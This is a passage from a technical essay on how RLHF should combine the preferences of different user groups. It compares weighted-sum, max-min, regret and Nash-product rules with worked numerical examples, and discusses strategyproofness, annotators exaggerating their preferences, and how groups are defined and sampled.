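The proofs also assume conditions that a real training run cannot meet. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that guarantees of this kind require an exact best response in each round, whereas developers train neural networks against approximate, learned rewards. It adds that widely deployed RLHF systems do not use such algorithms. The proofs assume convexity as well, and without it the nearest point may not be unique.

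### Results with Llama-2-7B

Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight language model. The method usually came closer to the target set than the methods they compared it with, but max-min training, the approach of MaxMin-RLHF, beat it in three of ten multi-group comparisons. Max-min training also achieved the higher minimum in one of two further tests, where the aim was to raise the lowest reward.

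A method no better than its rival would lose at most three of ten independent comparisons about 17% of the time. These comparisons share a base model, so they are probably not independent, and the evidence that projection is better is weaker than the count suggests. Measuring distance to the target set should also favour projection, which trains directly to reduce that distance, while max-min training raises the lowest reward without using the target. On the worst-case tests, which measure what max-min training optimises, the two methods won one each.

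The multi-group tests covered only the consensus goal, so malfare, the goal that lets a trainer choose a point between least squares and minimax, has only proofs to support it. The strongest practical argument for projection is that a developer who has one policy for each objective can try new thresholds and group weights without retraining the model.

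## The case for each rule and what it assumes about strength of preference

Under any training method, someone has to decide whether to maximize the sum of the groups' rewards or the lowest one. Suppose option a gives groups A and B rewards of 6 and 2, and option b gives them 4 and 3. With equal weights, the sum favors a, by 8 to 7. Max-min favors b, because its lowest reward is 3 instead of 2. Philosophers and economists have argued over this kind of choice since the 1950s, partly because they disagree about which comparisons between people make sense.

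### Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums

The economist John Harsanyi gave the main argument for adding in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. In its modern form it has three premises:

1. Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The overall moral ranking also follows expected utility.
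3. A prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone.

It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows why with little mathematics. We can treat each group as one person and scale its utility from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. V(x, y) is then the overall value when group A has utility x and group B has utility y, with V(0, 0) = 0.

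Now compare two coin flips. One gives (x, y) or (0, 0), and the other gives (x, 0) or (0, y). Group A has an even chance of x or 0 in both, and B has an even chance of y or 0, so by the third premise the flips are equally good. Therefore

V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y)

With B held at 0, getting x for certain is exactly as good for A as a probability x of its best outcome and otherwise its worst. So V(x, 0) is x times V(1, 0). The same reasoning for B gives

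V(x, y) = V(1, 0) × x + V(0, 1) × y

The premises suit language models fairly well, since a policy is a lottery over responses. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) restates the theorem for reward functions and notes that the theorem fails when the preferences rest on people's subjective probabilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the third premise still leave a rule close to a weighted sum.

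The theorem does not determine the weights, because its premises don't fix the size of V(1, 0), the value of giving A its best outcome and B its worst. Doubling A's utilities and halving its weight also leaves every ranking unchanged, so "equal weights" means nothing until the two scales share a unit. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem.

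Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This assumes that levels can be compared between people. Harsanyi instead got equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anyone.

Amartya Sen objected that the theorem adds up the wrong quantity. Utilities of this kind represent preferences among gambles, and they may not rise in proportion to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being, and two people share 10 units of well-being. Their total utility is 4.47 if each has 5 units, but 3.16 if one has all 10. A sum of utilities can therefore favour the worse off even when total well-being is unchanged, whereas utilitarians meant to add up well-being itself.

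In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" probably did not refer to one precise quantity that could differ from utility in this way. Measuring it by gambles is one reasonable way to make it precise, so the disagreement is largely about words.

This is a good defence of Harsanyi, but it gives less support for adding up learned rewards. A Bradley-Terry score reflects how consistently annotators choose one response over another, not which gambles they would accept, so the theorem supports adding these scores only if the two measures of preference strength happen to agree.

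### The egalitarian argument

Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* discusses Rawls's best-known complaint about utilitarianism, that it blurs the distinction between persons. For example, group A's extra two points under option a do not benefit group B.

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks which principles free and rational people would accept from a position of equality, without knowing what place in society they will have. Harsanyi's observer doesn't know this either but has an equal chance of each place, and so expects 4 from option a and 3.5 from option b. Rawls gives his parties no such probabilities, and they choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, which here is b. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two men disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake in decision theory.

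In his 1973 book *On Economic Inequality*, Sen makes an egalitarian argument using the example of a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as somebody else does. Suppose the other person's utility is the square root of their income. Maximising the sum of their utilities would give the other person 80 out of 100 units of income and the disabled person, who was already worse off, only 20. Max-min reverses the shares and leaves both with a utility of 4.47. The example is a strong reason to doubt the sum, but it doesn't prove max-min, because some of the power means between the two rules also give the disabled person the larger share.

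Max-min also has trouble when people gain at different rates. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), which studies how to share scarce resources between groups, considers one group that gains a great deal from each unit and another that gains almost nothing. Suppose there are ten units to share, and the first group's reward is 100 times (units received + 1), while the second's is units received + 1. Max-min gives all ten to the second group, for rewards of 100 and 11. Giving them to the first group would produce 1,100 and 1. Max-min therefore gives up 1,000 points for the first group to gain 10 for the second.

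Harsanyi (1975) raised a related objection in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. Suppose someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but must fly to Chicago to take it, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it favors the New York job however small the chance of a crash.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already separated his principle of fair distribution from the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty. This distinction deals with the example of the job in Chicago but not the ten units, where nothing is uncertain. Rawls also meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for small decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. An assistant used by millions of people is hard to place in either category.

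Ties under max-min can also be common. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) reports that 83% of the entries in a 2021 search-ranking task tied when judged by their worst score.

### The contractualist argument

Contractualists ask what the people affected could agree to. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an acceptable principle is one that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to AI. They argue that adding up preferences ignores how contested people's values are, and that stakeholders should instead negotiate standards for each role an AI system fills.

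Researchers often formalize agreement with the Nash product, which multiplies each party's gain over what it would get if talks failed. The formula shows the main difficulty with contractualism, which is that the result depends on this fallback and can favor the group that needs the deal less. If both groups would get 0 without an agreement, options a and b tie at 12. If B would get 1 anyway, the gains are (6, 1) and (4, 2), and B's preferred option, b, wins by 8 to 6. If A would get 1 instead, its preferred option, a, wins by 10 to 9.

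A contractualist can reply that only agreements made from a fair starting point count, as Rawls required, but someone then has to say which starting point is fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reduce conflicts by having many systems with different standards, so that fewer people have to share one. Groups A and B still need a fallback if they share an assistant.

### What each rule has to compare

If nobody can compare one person's utility with another's, no rule is acceptable. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) review the theorems behind this in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. If a rule must rank an option higher when everybody gains, must not reverse a clear ranking because of tiny changes in utility, and cannot use comparisons between people, then one fixed person's utility determines the whole ranking.

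The sum and max-min escape this result by using different comparisons. As Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains, a sum needs to compare gains and losses, so everyone's utility must have the same unit, but the zero points can differ. Max-min has to establish who is worse off, so it needs to compare levels. Changing only group B's scale in the original example shows what happens when these comparisons are wrong:

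| Change to B's rewards | Option a | Option b | Sum picks | Max-min picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2 | 4, 3 | a (8 to 7) | b (3 to 2) |
| Add 5 | 6, 7 | 4, 8 | a (13 to 12) | a (6 to 4) |
| Multiply by 3 | 6, 6 | 4, 9 | b (13 to 12) | a (6 to 4) |

Adding 5 raises B's reward equally under both options, so the difference between the two sums stays the same. But B is no longer the worse-off group, so max-min switches to a. Multiplying by 3 makes B's preference for b worth 3 points instead of 1, which outweighs A's 2-point preference for a, so the sum switches to b. Multiplying also changes B's reward level, and max-min again switches to a.

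Max-min is more robust than the sum when both groups' scales change in the same way. Replacing every reward r with 10 − 12/r preserves the order of the rewards and turns a into (8, 4) and b into (7, 6). Max-min still picks b, as it would after any such change that preserves the order. The sum switches from a to b because the gaps between the rewards have changed size.

Blackorby and Bossert report results that nearly single out each rule. When only levels are comparable, a rule that treats people alike and meets the two conditions on gains and tiny changes must judge options by one fixed position, such as the worst off or the best off. When levels and gains are both comparable and there are at least three people, a rule that meets a short list of conditions must be either the lexicographic version of max-min or one that follows the sum whenever the sums differ. The conditions include ignoring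 people whom a choice doesn't affect and not always favouring inequality.

Harsanyi adds that anyone who can compare levels on scales with meaningful gaps can also compare gains. If A's 4 is the same level as B's 2, and A's 6 is the same as B's 3, then two of A's points equal one of B's. But being able to compare gains isn't enough to tell who is worse off.

### Learned rewards have no zero

A Bradley-Terry model fit to each group's choices shows only the differences between rewards, for example that group A prefers option a by 2 points and group B prefers option b by 1. Rewards to (A, B) of (6, 2) for a and (4, 3) for b predict the same choices as (6, 7) for a and (4, 8) for b, but max-min picks b in the first case and a in the second. More comparisons would not help, because "the worst-off group" has no meaning for these rewards until somebody chooses a zero point for each group.

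The sum needs a common unit but no zero, and the unit that Bradley-Terry supplies is questionable. A point is the gap at which people choose the better response 73% of the time. This resembles a unit that Ng defends in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, with such units, a more sensitive person counts as gaining more from the same improvement. Suppose group B's annotators read more carefully and chose b 95% of the time instead of 73%. Their fitted preference would triple to 3 points and the sum would switch to b, even if they cared no more than before.

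One way to choose a zero is to measure each group's gain over a baseline policy, usually the model before training. If the baseline is worth 1 to each group on the original scale, the gains are (5, 1) for a and (3, 2) for b, and max-min picks b. If it is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, the gains are (2, 1) for a and (0, 2) for b, and max-min picks a. This baseline is easy to compute because the model already exists. But it treats every group as equally well off at the start, so max-min gives no extra weight to a group that the old model served badly.

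Regret measures how far each group falls short of its own best outcome. If a and b are the only options, option a gives regrets of 0 and 1, and option b gives 2 and 0. Option a therefore has the smallest maximum regret, 1. Adding 5 to B's rewards doesn't change the regrets, since B's best outcome also rises by 5. Applying the worst-case rule to regret therefore requires only a common unit, as the sum does. The two rules still differ if we add a compromise worth 5.4 to A and 2.5 to B. Its maximum regret is 0.6, so minimax regret picks it, while the sum picks a, by 8 to 7.9.

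Regret's weakness is that it depends on which options are available. Suppose we add a third option that is worth −2 to A and 6 to B. Nobody would choose it as a compromise, but it raises B's best outcome to 6, so B's regrets become 4 under a and 3 under b. Option b now has the smallest maximum regret, 3. A group can therefore gain influence from an extreme ideal that the trainer would never adopt.

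Some evidence suggests that minimising regret works well in training, though it comes from a different kind of worst case. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) consider an adversary that picks among plausible reward models instead of among groups. They trained one policy to maximise its lowest reward and another to minimise its largest regret, then scored both with a separate, more trusted reward model. The regret method peaked at 1.43 and the lowest-reward method at 0.79, while ordinary PPO, with no adversary, reached 1.20. Wang and colleagues explain that maximising the lowest reward can ignore how the original reward model ranks responses, whereas minimising regret uses that ranking. So a pessimistic rule can do worse than no protection at all, but the result doesn't show how minimising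 regret would divide benefits between groups A and B.

Training loss is the third common anchor, and the group-robust version of direct preference optimisation uses it. Added constants cancel out of the loss, and it has a natural zero at perfect prediction. But it measures how predictable a group's choices are, not how well the policy serves the group. If a group's annotators split 60 to 40 on every comparison, even a perfect model of their choices has an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for a group that splits 95 to 5. Minimising the largest loss could therefore keep training focused on the first group after the model has learned all it can about that group, while neglecting a group with much stronger preferences. Subtracting each group's lowest attainable loss would correct this, if the trainer can estimate that minimum.

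Regret is probably the best default of the three for a worst-case rule on learned rewards, provided that the trainer fixes a sensible menu of options in advance. Constraint sets avoid the problem that learned rewards have no natural zero point, but they require a threshold from each group and a common unit for violations.

### Which compromise people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule matches people's judgement. They asked adults in the United States to advise a local health department on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. Each proposal cut costs, waiting times or travel times, or lengthened lives, by different amounts for each group. In one example, the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts, in dollars:

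| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum picks proposal two and the Nash product picks proposal three. Participants chose the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers, and others also saw an area chart that showed the sum, a three-dimensional chart that showed the product, or both charts. Each condition had 102 people. The next table shows how often responses matched each rule when the two disagreed (216 responses per condition) and how often they matched both when the rules agreed (132 per condition). Guessing would give 33%.

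| Charts shown | Nash product | Sum | Both rules, when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

People clearly preferred the Nash choice to the sum, even when shown the chart designed to favour the sum. The low agreement without charts suggests that many participants struggled with numbers alone.

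It is less clear that they were following the Nash product in particular. The main scenarios used only the outcomes 1, 51 and 101. With equal groups, the sum and the product can then strictly disagree only when the sum picks 101 for two groups and 1 for the third, while the product picks 51 for everyone. Max-min also picks 51 for everyone in that case, so these results support protecting the worst-off group as much as they support maximizing the product.

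Moore and colleagues found the same preference for the Nash product in scenarios with outcomes drawn at random from 1 to 101. In a separate comparison, they found a strong preference for the Nash product over max-min. They also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the largest total to the largest minimum. Together, the evidence favours a rule between maximising the total and maximising the minimum.

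They then gave the scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of how to calculate each rule. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, favoured the Nash product over the sum even more than people did. But in the main scenarios where the two rules agreed, it picked their shared answer more often than chance only when the prompt described the Nash product alone. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models' answers were closer to chance. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

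The sum and the product rarely disagree in the existing datasets that Moore and colleagues examined. They differed in 89 of 12,600 cases in the Moral Machine data, which covers dilemmas for self-driving cars. In Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values for and against an action, they differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or 1.5%, though the paper gives the percentage as 15.

The experiment also made it easy to compare groups, because every group's benefit was in the same unit, such as dollars or days, and zero meant no change. People's preference for the Nash product therefore doesn't show how to set the zero that the Nash product needs for learned rewards.

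## When the worst-case rule protects a minority and when it does not

The worst-case rule does not always protect minorities, despite its reputation, because its formula contains only a list of groups and a measure of how badly each one fares. A minority benefits if it is listed as its own group, it is the worst served, the trainer has measured its rewards well, and some available policy would serve it better. The MaxMin-RLHF win-rate tests met the first condition because the researchers created the groups themselves. In practice, trainers have to identify the groups, and any of the four conditions can fail.

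### The worst-off group may be somebody else

Max-min may not protect a minority when the majority is the worse-off group. Suppose one policy gives group A, with 80% of users, a reward of 3 and group B, with 20%, a reward of 9, while another policy gives both groups 4. Max-min picks the second policy, which raises A's reward by 1 point and lowers B's by 5. An average weighted by group size picks the first, by 4.2 to 4.0, and so leaves the minority with more.

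A smaller and more extreme group can also displace the minority the trainer had in mind. In the bluntness example, A accepts 0 to 3 and B accepts 8 to 10. Suppose 1% of users, previously counted in A, form a new group C that accepts only 24.

| Rule | Setting without C | Setting with C | A's violation | B's violation | C's violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (q = 2) | 4 | 4.21 | 1.21 | 3.79 | 19.79 |
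| Minimax | 5.5 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Minimax with group sizes inside the maximum | 4 | 4.01 | 1.01 | 3.99 | 19.99 |

The minimax point is now halfway between A and C, and B has no influence on it, while the least-squares point barely moves. Under minimax, B's violation rises from 2.5 to 3.5, and the assistant goes from too gentle for B to too blunt.

The worst-case rule is defensible if the aim was to help whoever is worst off, since C was the worst-off group and its violation fell from 18.5 to 10.5. But each member of C gained 8 points, each member of A lost 8, and A has 79 times as many members. A trainer who adopted the rule to protect B would have helped C instead.

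Putting group sizes inside the maximum removes almost all of C's influence, but also most of B's. Neither formula specifies which groups are entitled to protection, so somebody has to decide that in order to protect a group of 20% and not a group of 1%.

### Exaggeration pays

The results above assume that groups report their preferences honestly. If B claims to accept only 12 to 14, the minimax setting moves to 7.5, halfway between 3 and 12, and B's true violation falls from 2.5 to 0.5. Least squares moves from 4 to 4.8, so B's true violation falls only from 4 to 3.2.

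Under minimax, each point of exaggeration by one of the two outermost groups moves the setting by half a point, whatever the group's size. Under least squares, it moves the setting by a fraction of a point equal to the group's share of the population. If C claimed to accept only 30 instead of 24, the minimax setting would move by 3 points and the least-squares setting by 0.06.

Group A can exaggerate too. If A and B are the only groups, A's best answer to an exaggerating B is to claim that it accepts only 0. B can then claim to accept only 16, which puts the minimax setting at 8, and A can't push it back because the scale ends at 0. At that setting B has no violation and A has a violation of 5. Under least squares, A ends up claiming 0 and B claiming 30, which gives a setting of 6 and true violations of 3 for A and 2 for B. So when both groups exaggerate, least squares comes closer to the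 honest minimax result than minimax does. Both outcomes depend on where the scale happens to end, which is a poor basis for a compromise.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes this in terms of menus. The other people's reports fix the menu of outcomes that one person could bring about by varying their own report, and a strategyproof rule always gives that person their favourite. If A reports honestly, B could get any minimax setting from 0 to 16.5 by choosing its claim, but an honest report gets it 5.5. Under the weighted average of violations (q = 1), B's menu runs only from 0 to 3, and an honest report gets it 3, the best setting on that menu.

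Economists study this problem as choosing where to put a public facility, such as a library, on a street. Each person has one ideal location, and their dissatisfaction equals its distance from the library. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye, 2013) covers every exponent in the family. Placing the library at the median of the reported locations is strategyproof, because someone to the right of the median can shift it only by reporting a location to its left, which moves the library further away from them.

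For an exponent q, the median's objective value is at most 2^(1 − 1/q) times that of the best location, and no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee.

| q | Worst-case cost of the median, relative to the best location |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 1.87 |
| infinity | 2.00 |

To see why no strategyproof rule does better, suppose two people live at 0 and 1. Placing the library at either home only matches the figure in the table, so a better rule must choose some point y strictly between them. Suppose instead that the second person really lives at y. By the same reasoning, the rule must place the library strictly between 0 and y. But that person could get the library at their own home by claiming to live at 1, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

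Honest reporting therefore has no disadvantage under the weighted average on a line, and its disadvantage is greatest under minimax. In the bluntness example, B cannot manipulate the weighted average, but that rule also ignores B. It selects the weighted median, 3, where B's violation is 5, twice the minimax value.

Choosing at random can lower the factor of 2 to 1.5, the lowest that any strategyproof rule can achieve. A rule by Procaccia and Tennenholtz does this by picking the leftmost report a quarter of the time, the rightmost a quarter of the time and their midpoint otherwise. If B accepted only 8, claiming 12 would bring the midpoint 2 points closer but put the right-hand outcome 4 points too far. The midpoint is twice as likely, so B would gain nothing. But the rule is only guaranteed to be strategyproof when each person has a single ideal point. If B accepts 8 to 10, it can cut its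 expected violation from 2.5 to 2 by reporting only 10.

Behaviour has more than one dimension, and the median's guarantees can be weaker there than on a line. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under Lp-norm Social Cost*, analyse a plane and take the median of each coordinate separately. For every q from 1 to 2, the combined distance can be up to 1.41 times the minimum, so the rule no longer guarantees even the smallest average distance. For larger q, the factors match those on a line and are the best possible for a strategyproof rule that treats people alike and makes no random choices. They also study a rule that picks the average location half the time and a random person's location otherwise. For the largest distance among n people, its factor is 2 − 1/n, which is 1.5 for two people and 1.99 for a hundred, so it barely improves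 the worst case for a large population.

### Strategyproof preference learning

Annotators who compare responses don't report a location, but they can still misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that MaxMin-RLHF is vulnerable to such misreporting. In their example, responses have two traits. Labeler 1 cares only about the first, and labeler 2 cares equally about both. Response a has half a unit of each trait, and response b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

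| | Reward from a | Reward from b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1, pretending to dislike the second trait | 0 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |

With honest labels, max-min picks a, whose lowest reward is 0.5. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second trait, a appears to give them no reward, so max-min picks b and labeler 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the policy can mix the two responses, lying still raises labeler 1's true reward, but only to about 0.64.

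Methods that maximise average welfare have the same weakness. In another construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues, one labeler claims to care intensely about a trait that matters to nobody, and the trained policy switches from a response that everyone else likes to one that is of almost no value to any of them. The example is extreme because the other labelers' preferences are so mild that the liar's claimed preference is as strong as all of theirs combined. Putting everybody's rewards on the same scale would rule it out. But it shows that one person can sway an average despite being a small share of the total.

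Complete protection against lying can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labelers. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or have at most two possible outcomes. If the rule can choose randomly, it must be a lottery over rules of those two kinds.

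Suppose ten people each have a favourite response that is worth 1 to them and 0 to the other nine, and all ten value one shared response at almost 1. The shared response gives a total reward of nearly 10, whereas following a randomly chosen person gives 1. The theorem does not apply to the median only because, when preferences lie on a line, each step away from a person's ideal point makes the outcome worse for that person.

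Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate honesty. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate reward model to each labeler, takes the median of the labelers' weights on each trait, and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within the margin of error. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each labeler supplies, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The guarantee requires that the policy can set each trait independently, which is a strong condition for text because more detailed answers are generally longer.

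They also prove that the method approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. The proof relies on the median weight approaching the mean weight, which happens if disagreement is symmetric. With groups of 80% and 20%, the median stays at the majority's weight however many people take part, so I would not use this method to protect group B.

Another option is to discard strength of preference. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that a trainer can get a strategyproof rule by reducing each person's report to a vote on every query, since people can't exaggerate the strength of a preference when only their vote counts. Picking one person at random and following their preferences is also strategyproof. With groups A and B, that lottery gives B an average violation of 4, no better than least squares with honest reports.

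Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim lower and limit how much a group can get by lying. If the group has a share w of the population, the probability that the policy gives its favourite response can never exceed

γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ = 1

When γ₁ is 1, a lying group of 20% gets its favourite at most 20% of the time, and when γ₁ is 0.5, it does so at most 60% of the time. Members may still be tempted to lie, but these limits, which the worst-case rule lacks, prevent a small group from taking over the policy.

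Participants can also gain influence by using several accounts, a problem Conitzer and colleagues raise. Under a weighted rule, an attacker needs enough accounts to change the weights, but under minimax a handful may be enough, provided the trainer recognises them as a separate group. If some of B's members posed as a new group that accepts only 13, the setting would move to 8 and B's violation would fall to zero.

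### Hidden and overlapping groups

Group C moved the minimax point by 8 because the trainer listed it separately. If its members had stayed in group A, they would have had almost no effect. The same preferences produce very different results depending on how the trainer groups people. In the table below, each cluster's position is the least-squares setting for its members, and the final setting is the minimax point between the clusters.

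| Clusters | Setting | A's violation | B's violation | C's violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 4.21 | 1.21 | 3.79 | 19.79 |
| A with C, and B | 5.63 | 2.63 | 2.37 | 18.37 |
| A, and B with C | 6.83 | 3.83 | 1.17 | 17.17 |
| A, B and C | 13.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

B does best when C's members share its cluster, because they pull the cluster's position upwards. MaxMin-RLHF leaves the number of clusters to the designer, and this seemingly technical choice can affect the outcome more than the choice between least squares and minimax. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a cluster may predict comparisons well without matching any real community or stable set of values. They suggest checking whether the clusters reappear in resampled data and whether they predict answers to new questions.

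Kim and colleagues show that one cannot tell from anonymous comparisons how many people share each favourite. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly, and a is the favourite of half the population. If instead half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b, every pair still splits evenly, but a is nobody's favourite. No method that uses only the pairwise percentages can distinguish these populations. Kim and colleagues compute the range of group sizes consistent with the data and choose a policy that suits that range.

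Overlapping groups cause another problem. If a trainer lists women, men, older users and younger users, everybody appears twice and the shares add up to 200%. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the usual formula for combining groups by their shares then no longer applies. A worst-case rule doesn't need shares, but it can miss a badly served combination of groups. Suppose the assistant satisfies 90% of older men and younger women but only 10% of younger men and older women, and all four combinations are equally common. Each listed group then has a satisfaction rate of 50%, so a trainer comparing them would see no difference.

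Listing every combination would fix this, but ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 annotators would average fewer than ten per combination. Wu and Bodhwani also note that when each perspective counts equally, dividing one into two gives it more influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Exact duplicates don't change the minimax result, because the maximum of two equal numbers is the same as either, but separating a group's most extreme members from the rest can change it.

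### Small samples

Small groups supply few comparisons, so a trainer using the worst-case rule may misjudge which group is worse off and help the wrong one. Suppose an assistant satisfies a majority 50% of the time and a minority 55% of the time, and the trainer estimates these rates from 1,000 majority comparisons and 30 minority comparisons. The minority's estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the minority has roughly a 29% chance of looking worse off when it isn't. If its true rate were 45%, it would have the same chance of looking better off, and the rule would then give it no help.

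Noise in the estimates becomes a bigger problem as the number of groups grows. Suppose ten groups are all satisfied exactly half the time, and the trainer estimates each rate from 50 responses. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 39% on average, so the worst-case rule would train the model to correct a disadvantage that doesn't exist. Noise makes small groups look worst more often than they should, but the extra attention doesn't reliably help them, because a reward model fitted to a few comparisons is also unreliable about what would help. Under a weighted rule, an error about a group that makes up 1% of the population gets only 1% of the weight.

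Updating the weights gradually, as in group-robust preference optimisation, can't correct an error caused by a small, fixed dataset. Wu and Bodhwani mention partial pooling, which moves each small group's estimate towards the overall average. If the minority's estimate is 40%, the overall rate is 50% and the two are weighted equally, the pooled estimate is 45%. This steadies the estimate but hides part of any real difference, which was the original objection to pooled training. A trainer should at least report how many comparisons support each group's estimate.

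### Whom to ask for more feedback

A more direct remedy is to collect more data from the people whose preferences the model predicts badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to divide a limited budget of human labels when an AI simulator supplies the rest. Each person has a score of 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them, and replacing a simulated label with a true one removes that label's error. Their method, WAPA, repeatedly buys the label with the largest value of

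estimated error × the person's weight × (the person's score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The designer sets the weight, for example doubling it for the application's intended users. The exponent ρ controls how much priority people with low scores get. At ρ = 1, scores don't affect priority. At ρ = −5, a label for someone with a score of 0.77 counts 1.8 times as much as an equally useful label for someone at 0.90. Ding and colleagues prove that if only one allocation maximises the lowest score, it is the best allocation when ρ is low enough, whatever the fixed weights are. Group sizes also stop mattering in the minimax limit.

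The true error is unknown until someone collects the label, so WAPA estimates it using three other language models. If the simulator gives one response a 90% chance of being preferred and the other models average 40%, the expected squared error is 0.49. If their average is also 90%, it is 0.09.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on collections of simulated people, with a random 10% as the favoured group. At ρ = 1, doubling that group's weight raised its average score by 9 to 10 points and gave it more than a third of the label budget, but lowered the average both overall and among the worst-represented tenth of people. Lowering ρ to −5 while keeping the double weight restored 1.2 to 1.5 points to that tenth, but reduced the favoured group's gain. Protecting a group chosen in advance can therefore conflict with protecting whoever is worst off, because both draw on the same budget.

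When Ding and colleagues trained policies with true labels on 20% of comparisons, they recovered 75% to 86% of the gap in average score between training on simulated labels alone and training on true labels alone. This is a useful reduction in labeling, but the choice of priorities contributed little to it. In two of the collections they compared four settings of the weight and ρ, and for people seen in training no average score varied by more than 0.13 points. WAPA scored at least 0.37 points higher than choosing labels at random. Finding labels that are probably wrong seems to matter more than deciding whose labels to correct first. The "human" labels for these policies came from synthetic preferences, so the study doesn't establish how well the method finds real people whose preferences a simulator predicts wrongly.

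### Groups that no policy can serve well

More data won't help a group if no available policy suits it. Suppose a group E, again 1% of users taken from A, speaks a language that the model handles badly. E's violation is 12 − 0.01x at a bluntness of x, so changing the bluntness hardly helps. Including E moves the minimax setting from 5.5 to 14.85. This lowers E's violation by 0.09, but raises A's from 2.5 to 11.85 and B's from 2.5 to 4.85.

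Philosophers use "levelling down" for a change that makes the better-off worse off and helps nobody. The worst-case rule permits this when options tie. If E's violation were exactly 12 everywhere, every setting from 0 to 15 would tie, including 15, where both other groups fare much worse than at 5.5. With the tiny gain for E, the rule requires this sacrifice from the other two groups.

Defenders of the rule can adjust it in several ways:

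1. Minimise the largest regret, so that each group's best available outcome becomes its zero.
2. Use the lexicographic rule, which breaks ties by the next-largest violation.
3. Cap the violations, for example by counting anything above 5 as 5, and break ties lexicographically.
4. Cap the worst-off group's influence by minimising half the weighted average violation plus half the largest violation.

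The table gives the setting that each version chooses when the third group is C, which accepts only 24, and when it is E.

| Rule | With group C | With group E |
|---|---|---|
| Plain minimax | 13.5 | 14.85 |
| Largest regret | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Lexicographic | 13.5 | 14.85 |
| Violations capped at 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Half average, half largest | 13.5 | 3 |

Using regret keeps E from determining the compromise. E's violation would be 11.7 even at a bluntness of 30, so its regret at 5.5 is only 0.245, and the other groups decide the setting. Regret doesn't change the result for C, because a setting of 24 would satisfy C completely, so its regret equals its violation. The incentive to exaggerate also remains the same. E's small regret doesn't mean that E is well served, because its members need a model that handles their language, which no bluntness setting can provide.

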